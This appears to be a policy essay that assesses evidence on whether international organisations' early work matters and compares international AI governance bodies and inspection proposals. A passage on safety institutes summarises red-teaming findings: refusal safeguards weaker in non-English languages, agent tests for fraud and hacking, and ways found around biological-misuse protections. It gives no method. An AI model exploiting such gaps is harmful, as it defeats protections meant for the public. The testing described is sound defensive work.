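To explain why some organisations do better than others, Gray looked at the quality and independence of their staff. There were no comparable records of staff quality, so Gray used a proxy, the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for working in difficult cities. The supplement was zero in Brussels and 50% in Freetown, where the Mano River Union has its headquarters. Organisations in more difficult cities were more likely to be zombies, and those whose secretariats had more independence were more likely to be alive.

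Gray doubts that founders deliberately put organisations they don't care about in unattractive cities, since governments need not create an organisation they expect to fail. Gray's best example is the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, based in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was relatively prosperous when its neighbours chose it, and the secretariat struggled to recruit senior staff only later, as conditions in the city worsened. The founders can't have planned that decline, so this case is better evidence than a simple comparison of cities. But Guyana's troubles could also have hurt Caribbean trade directly.

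Gray's classification cannot show whether an active organisation increases trade, because meetings and trade are both criteria for counting an organisation as alive. A group whose members trade heavily for unrelated reasons needs only one meeting a year to qualify. The study provides stronger evidence that many organisations keep working without visible progress than that their work produces progress.

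### Powers on paper and powers in use

Gray measured independence with a scale by the political scientist Yoram Haftel, which scores what a secretariat does in practice rather than what its treaty allows. The scale runs from 0, for no institutions above the member governments, to 5, for institutions that are the main decision-makers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations scored 1 because its institutions existed mostly in name. The Andean Community in South America rose from 2 to 3 after a 1993 reform let its institutions amend proposals instead of only giving advice.

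This measures activity better than counting the powers in a treaty does, but it is more exposed to reverse causation. A treaty's text stays the same when governments lose interest, but a secretariat can use its powers only as long as governments let it. High scores may therefore reflect continuing government support.

In a 2007 study of regional economic bodies, Haftel linked regular meetings of senior officials to fewer armed disputes among members. The meetings may have helped, but governments on bad terms also find it harder to meet. In 2001 Algeria tried to revive the Arab Maghreb Union with a summit, which collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. A quarrel prevented that meeting, so a researcher comparing meetings with disputes could easily mistake the effect for the cause.

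Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer and colleagues study organisations' policy output, meaning the decisions they adopt. Output is easier to count than influence and shows whether an organisation is deadlocked. But it doesn't show whether governments act on the decisions, and an organisation can raise its count by splitting one resolution into two.

Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) comes closer to measuring results, using governments' evaluations of international organisations and a survey of the organisations' staff. Organisations performed better when they were free in practice from governments' narrow interests. That freedom depended less on formal rules than on alliances with groups outside government and on how technically complex the work was. This suggests that a young body could gain from building such alliances early. But Lall compares organisations at roughly one point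 in time, so his data don't show whether the alliances came before the good performance. Donor governments also wrote many of the evaluations and may give higher marks to organisations whose work they already like.

### Joining a court and seeing it act

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons, 2016) came closest to separating the effect of joining a body from the effect of its work. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Since July 2002 it has had authority over crimes committed in member states or by their citizens, and the UN Security Council can refer other cases to it. It has no police force, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects.

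Jo and Simmons studied 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, 52 of which had ratified the court's statute by 2011. For each year from 1989 to 2011, they used a dataset based on media reports to count the civilians whom government forces had killed intentionally. They then estimated two effects:

- Ratification multiplied the expected number of killings by 0.531, so 100 deaths would become about 53.
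- One additional court action a year, sustained over three years, multiplied it by 0.570, so 100 deaths would become 57. Actions included preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants.

The two effects are not comparable, even though they look almost equal, because a state ratifies once while the court can keep adding cases. The second estimate is at best a rough guide to small changes. If it held without limit, five more actions a year would reduce killings by 94%, which is hard to believe.

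The estimate for court actions also has a more basic weakness, because Jo and Simmons counted actions worldwide, which gives every country the same figure in a given year. Although the dataset covers 101 countries, the estimate therefore depends mainly on comparing its 23 years with one another, and the court existed in fewer than half of them. They allowed for the court's existence and for other changes over time, but it is difficult to separate the effect of a gradually busier court from the effects of everything else that changed in the 2000s. Counting investigations by country would give more variation, but that comparison would be biased too, because the court chooses the most violent countries to investigate.

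The estimate for ratification has the usual selection problem. An openGlobalRights critique of an earlier version of the study argues that governments planning atrocities had good reason to stay out. It adds that Jo and Simmons acknowledged that killings had often begun to fall a year or so before ratification. Some governments may also have joined because they expected the court to prosecute only the rebels fighting them.

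Sudan and Libya illustrate another difficulty. Neither had joined the court, but the Security Council gave it authority over crimes in both. Jo and Simmons acknowledge that the court's indictments had little effect there. But their comparison counts any killings by these governments as killings by non-members, which makes membership look better.

Jo and Simmons tried to reduce the selection problem by matching members with similar non-members, and found much the same effects. They accept that unmeasured differences may remain. They later corrected an error that had duplicated some observations of rebel groups, but this did not change the results for governments or the finding that ratification did not seem to reduce killings by rebels.

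The effects may work partly through national law. Ratification made stronger national laws on international crimes more likely, and each step towards such laws reduced killings by governments by about 39%. Jo and Simmons report in their openGlobalRights summary that killings fell most where the court had jurisdiction and human rights groups were growing. If so, the court's influence depends partly on the work of prosecutors and campaigners in each country.

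Kenya shows how hard it is to credit a court for a fall in violence. The ICC charged Uhuru Kenyatta over the violence after the 2007 election. Kenyatta later became president, and the case collapsed after witnesses had been bribed or killed. The next election was much less violent, but Kenyatta had campaigned against the court, and the critique suggests that this helped former enemies unite. If so, the court may have reduced violence by giving rival politicians a common opponent rather than by making them fear punishment.

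Researchers still disagree about whether the ICC deters atrocities. Dancy (2024) describes some who think international criminal law partly deters them, others who think it very unlikely to deter any, and a third group who think it may increase violence. Resolving this disagreement would only partly show whether early activity causes influence and compliance, because the ICC had its legal powers before it opened its first investigation. The study is most useful as evidence that a body's actions may matter separately from membership.

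### When activity backfires

Activity can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and handling reactor fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes. The help may have given their scientists useful skills or freed money for military work.

But a government that wants a bomb has a good reason to request this kind of help, which may explain part of the link. The finding is a warning to new bodies that hope to win support by offering benefits before they can inspect how states use them. It doesn't show that inspections or monitoring encourage weapons programmes.

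### A test that would settle more

Researchers would learn more from bodies that started late for reasons unrelated to their political support. For example, a flood might destroy a preparatory commission's equipment and delay its first inspections by two years without changing its members' commitment. If compliance were lower in many bodies delayed by such accidents, the delays would probably be the reason. A delay caused by a major donor's refusal to pay would not be useful evidence, because the refusal is a sign of weak support.

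Accidents won't delay every body they hit, and some of the others will start late anyway. Researchers can allow for this with

effect of starting early = difference in average compliance ÷ difference in the share starting early.

For example, 80% of the bodies without accidents might start early, compared with 30% of those with accidents, a difference of 0.5. If compliance averages 66% without accidents and 61% with them, the estimated effect of starting early is 5 points divided by 0.5, or 10 points. This estimate is valid only if accidents affect compliance solely by delaying the start.

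Researchers would have to measure every body at the same interval after its treaty was signed, such as ten years, because counting from the start of work would give bodies that started early and late different deadlines. They would also need to include treaties whose bodies failed or never opened. To compare activity across different organisations, they could follow Gray's policy brief for the United Nations University, which proposes measuring an organisation's meetings and activities against its own past level.

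The main obstacle is the number of bodies needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

bodies, where s is the standard deviation of compliance between bodies and d is the difference between the groups. If s is 20 points and d is 5, as in the example, each group needs about 250 bodies. That is 500 in total, nearly as many as all the international organisations in the historical count, and accidents delayed only some of those.

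A single preparatory commission could run a more practical test by comparing countries. It could offer trial inspections to every state that had signed its treaty and draw lots to decide which half went first. The two halves should then start with similar levels of support on average. Detecting a 10-point difference from the visits would require about 63 states in each half. The Chemical Weapons Convention had just enough signatories for this in January 1993, with 130.

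Some states would refuse a visit, but researchers should still count them in the half they were assigned to by lot, because the states that accept are probably more cooperative to begin with. Before visits to the second half began, researchers could compare how many states in each half had ratified the treaty and how many had passed the necessary laws. After the treaty took effect, they could check how accurate the states' declarations were. They would need evidence from outside the inspections, such as satellite images or air samples, because inspections themselves uncover violations.

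The lottery would test whether early visits change the countries that receive them. It could not test whether starting early raises the standing of the whole body, because the countries in both halves are members and would hear about each other's visits.

Researchers could run a weaker test with existing records. The Covid pandemic stopped much international travel in March 2020, for reasons unrelated to any government's support for aviation safety or the chemical weapons ban. They could compare countries due for an audit or inspection just before then with those due just after. This would test the effect of delaying an established body's work, not the effect of a new body's early work, but it would not require a new treaty.

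## How do the international AI bodies compare?

International AI bodies are too few and too new for a statistical test of their effects. The oldest in the table below grew out of work that began in 2019, and two others depend on treaties that have too few known ratifications to take effect. Their members, powers and work so far are easier to compare. In a few cases, a company or government has visibly responded to one of these bodies.

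| | Members | Legal form | Powers | Practical work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries at their merger | Non-binding | Advise, define terms, publish companies' reports | Research, definitions, company reports |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Non-binding | Test models that members can obtain | Three rounds of joint tests |
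| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Treaty, not in force | Review members' reports | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | General Assembly resolution | Assess evidence, host debate | First dialogue, July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Treaty, two known approvals | Coordinate rules, training and trade | Preparation only |
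| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Non-binding | None | None yet |
| US-China dialogue | Two countries | Non-binding | Exchange information | Talks |

The US-China talks are bilateral, but most of the companies that build the strongest models are based in those two countries.

### Definitions from the OECD

In May 2019, the OECD adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments, and it revised them in 2024. Under these principles, governments and companies should make AI transparent, secure and accountable. The principles are a recommendation, so they create no legal duty.

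France and Canada wanted a body that would turn such principles into practical projects. The United States stayed out at first because it feared the group would encourage regulation, then joined in 2020, partly to counter China. That June, 14 countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Its expert groups studied subjects such as data sharing and the effect of AI on jobs, but governments had no duty to use the results, and the reports seem to have had little influence on national policy. In July 2024, its members merged it with the OECD's AI work.

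The OECD has had more influence through its definition of an AI system, which it updated in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and the Council of Europe's AI convention use nearly the same wording. The non-binding definition became binding law in the EU, much as the supplier groups' export lists did in their member states. But the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so the OECD changed how the law defines AI but probably didn't affect the EU's decision to regulate it.

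Since 2025 the OECD has also published companies' unverified answers to questions about how they follow a voluntary code that the G7 wrote in 2023. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered in the first round.

### Joint tests by safety institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which are government teams that test advanced models. A year later, a network of such teams held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. The network has no treaty and no power over companies, but it started practical work before it had settled its own rules.

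In the first joint test, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same exercises on Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They found that small differences in method, such as how a tester hosted the model, could change the score. This matters because any future agreement with a safety threshold would depend on two laboratories getting the same answer.

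The second exercise covered ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Testers translated thousands of prompts and checked whether two models refused harmful requests as reliably as in English. Safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

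The institutes did not need the developers' permission to test the models in the first two rounds because those models were available to download, just as scientists could measure CFC-11 over Korea without China's permission. Testing an unreleased model requires the company's cooperation, which national institutes have arranged through their own agreements with companies, outside the network.

The network has also had to adapt to a change of government in Washington. In 2025 the United States dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. That December, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its joint tests quite well.

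### A human rights treaty short of ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is binding and covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security.

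The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed in their own name. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified.

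The convention's duties are strongest for public authorities. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which was already law when the convention opened for signature, so the EU can comply fully without changing how it treats companies.

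### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and must publish a yearly report that does not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

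The obvious model for the AI panel is the IPCC, but the panel doesn't need governments to approve its summaries line by line. This lets it work faster, but without their endorsement. It competes with the International AI Safety Report, which some thirty governments backed after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

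The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that neither UN body can produce binding rules and that the UN has not discussed a treaty on AI. He is right about their formal powers, but the IPCC could not make binding rules either, and negotiations on a climate treaty opened within months of its first report.

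### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia also signed.

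Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. Most are developing countries, but they don't form a closed bloc, since Kenya also belongs to the network of safety institutes and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe convention.

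**Is it in force?** The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation is probably not in force in early December 2026. It needs three ratifications, and only two are publicly known. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, in a decision printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government followed with a decree published on 18 November. According to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), the decree requires the foreign ministry to notify China of Russia's acceptance. Both approvals are domestic decisions, and a state binds itself towards others only when it delivers its formal consent. A third government could provide the remaining ratification at any time.

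According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, the organisation is to match countries that need AI technology with others that can supply it, train officials and experts, and encourage open-source software. It is also to align national strategies, rules and technical standards, and to cooperate with the UN. It covers only civilian AI, and its listed functions don't include inspecting laboratories, licensing models or punishing members.

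WAICO probably couldn't adopt binding principles without a new treaty, although Magliveras suggests it could. An organisation can normally bind its members only if its founding treaty gives it that power, and functions such as sharing practices and building consensus don't imply that power. WAICO's founding treaty appears to be binding, but the decisions the body makes under it appear to be mostly advice.

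A Council, supported by a Secretariat, meets in plenary session at least once a year and elects its own chair. At least two-thirds of all members must be present. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, at least 20 must attend, and if only 20 attend and all vote, 14 votes can carry a decision.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote |
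|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras rounds down to get 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. But 13 votes out of 20 is 65%, less than two-thirds, and one out of two is only half.

Abstentions could lower the number of votes needed for a decision. Many international bodies treat a member that abstains as not voting. WAICO's Council has yet to write its rules of procedure, but if it adopts that rule and eight of the 20 members present abstain, eight of the remaining 12 votes are enough. If there were only three members, and two attended and one of those abstained, a single vote could decide.

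The rule makes WAICO less prone to deadlock than the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the biological weapons talks, where one state can block any decision. It also lets fewer than half of the members decide for everyone when many are absent, though this matters less because the decisions are not binding.

**Funding and withdrawal.** WAICO members will pay yearly dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes. If one member paid 50 units, eight paid 10 each and twenty paid one each, the largest contributor would supply a third of the dues but have one of 29 votes. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. A member can leave with a year's notice but still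 owes any unpaid dues.

### The case for WAICO and against it

Supporters of the new AI cooperation organisation say that countries without leading AI companies have had too little influence. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, telling the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". President Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South, and Kazakhstan's president thought it could become a leading institution. The complaint is fair when applied to the older groups. Kenya is the only African country in the network of safety institutes, and only about thirty governments backed the 2023 and 2024 summit statements on AI safety.

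Governments also hope for practical benefits. In BelTA's *Pertsov* (2026), senior Belarusian official Vladimir Pertsov says Belarus expects to exchange methods and legal practices, train professionals and develop standards with other members. Governments mostly want to do these things anyway, and a body with no power to punish can help with them. Pertsov also mentions a joint laboratory between Belarus's academy of sciences and Jilin University in China, but the two institutions agreed to that between themselves.

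Critics see the body as a Chinese project that is international in name only. Magliveras writes that China alone has devised and carried out the project so far, and cites a Carnegie Endowment analyst who expects China to use it to influence the UN's discussions. A platform that matches buyers with suppliers would also help Chinese companies find customers, though it could help the buyers too. If Western governments stay away, the standards the body promotes may compete with theirs, as in the "soft law against hard law" disputes over India's nuclear trade.

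Magliveras's more practical objection is that a low threshold for entry into force lets an organisation start work with very few members. With only three, it would hardly be an international organisation. That risk looks moderate, because 37 governments have signed besides China and the agreement requires little of them. Because it requires so little, many quick ratifications wouldn't show that WAICO had changed anyone's behaviour.

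A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China would push to get WAICO running and focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). No joint test, standard or training programme has yet appeared under WAICO's name.

### The Paris Call and the US-China talks

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

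Companies participate directly here, which is unusual among the bodies in this comparison and sensible when they hold the information. But "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide what it must do. The wording resembles the "appropriate measures" of many treaties, but it creates no legal obligation.

The United States and China have begun their own talks outside these bodies. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no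 written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

An incident channel can be useful without a treaty, because both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. An unwritten promise about military decisions is much weaker, because neither side could check whether a human in the other's command centre had made a decision or merely approved an AI's.

### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

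In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need a body like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Guterres welcomed the general idea the next month. The comparison appeals to people who think that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that companies and countries won't keep voluntary promises when they are competing. Critics mostly doubt that AI inspectors would have anything to measure that is as easy to count as uranium.

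The best candidate is computing power. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that such chips are detectable, countable and possible to withhold, and that very few companies can make them. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

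operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

Running at 40% of capacity, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk at that level. An inspector who knew the number of chips and how long they ran could therefore estimate whether a company had reached the threshold.

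Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sketches how inspectors could check what AI chips were used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would check whether the training described could have produced the snapshots. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a secret project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the developer owned ten thousand chips or a million. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, a problem the IAEA has long had with undeclared sites, so governments would also have to track who owns the chips.

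Counting chips works less well over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take an eighth of that in two years, and the same 10,000 chips could train it in under four days. The IAEA has kept its plutonium threshold at 8 kg for decades, but an AI agency would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and each reduction would bring in more companies and universities.

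A finished model is even harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Nuclear accounting detects theft because the stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Developers also publish some models for anyone to download, and no inspectorate could recall those.

Private ownership need not prevent inspections. The IAEA inspects private power plants and the OPCW inspects private chemical factories, because the host governments have accepted inspections and passed laws to allow them. Protecting trade secrets is harder. A model's weights are as easy to carry off as the microbes that drug companies worried about, and may have cost far more to produce. Shavit's scheme tries to protect the weights by letting inspectors check them without taking them away.

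Slow negotiation is also a serious problem. Nearly three years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the adoption of the IAEA's statute, and general inspections came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. A treaty that fixed technical limits for AI would probably be out of date before it took effect. Negotiators could let a body change the limits by vote, as the Montreal Protocol does, but governments accepted that arrangement for about a hundred chemicals whose uses they understood fairly well.

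The IAEA analogy is weakest on which countries would have to accept inspection. IAEA safeguards largely exempt the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency built on that model would inspect every country except the United States and China, where most of the risk comes from. If it inspected those two, it would be closer to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union refused, or to an arms control treaty between two rivals. Enforcement would have the same gap, since both countries can veto Security Council action.

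Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), borrowing from aviation and finance. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions based on whether their governments regulate AI developers properly. Members would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised chips. This avoids relying on the Security Council and gives companies a commercial reason to want good regulation at home. It would work against a mid-sized country that depends on foreign chips and customers, but would be far less effective against the United States, which controls much of the supply chain, or China, which is building its own.

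Inspection would therefore be most useful for the next very large training run, if the United States and China both wanted assurance about each other. It would not contain existing models, and it could only delay smaller developers in catching up. Supporters of an agency can reasonably answer that a delay of two or three years is worthwhile if it gives developers time to make the models safe. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast the safety work goes, which an inspectorate doesn't control.

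### Two ways to start a treaty

Singapore has proposed a framework convention on AI. Governments used this kind of treaty for ozone and climate, and it leaves the demanding duties to later agreements. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because a government can join without knowing what AI will look like in five years. But the results can differ widely. The ozone convention led to deep cuts in CFCs, while the climate convention led to targets that the United States refused and Canada abandoned.

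On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). A declaration in that time is quite possible. WAICO went from proposal to signature in just under a year, but one government wrote most of the plan, and the plan contained no demanding duties. A binding treaty with inspectors would take longer. The Council of Europe began negotiating its much milder convention in 2022, mostly among like-minded governments, and it is still not in force.

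### Has any government or laboratory changed course?

A summit, rather than a standing body, drew the clearest response from several companies. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the weeks before the deadline, and xAI released a draft. The timing is hard to explain without the summit, although several other signatories published nothing in time. This is good evidence that the summit influenced what companies publish, but because they wrote the policies themselves and can rewrite them, it is poor evidence that the summit influenced what they build.

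Testing by national safety institutes has led companies to change some products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within a day. The British institute found more than a dozen ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Anthropic described similar work, including an attack that led it to restructure some safeguards. These fixes came from agreements between a company and a government, and the network of institutes deserves at most a little credit, for helping its members test in comparable ways. The companies also had their own reasons to fix security flaws, so these cases don't show that they would accept unwelcome advice, such as to postpone a release.

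Governments have responded to these bodies mainly by creating institutions and borrowing their wording. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up or designated safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and the EU adopted the OECD's definition of AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a non-binding declaration. There appears to be no public case of a company cancelling or delaying a model because an international body asked it to, and none of these bodies can require it.
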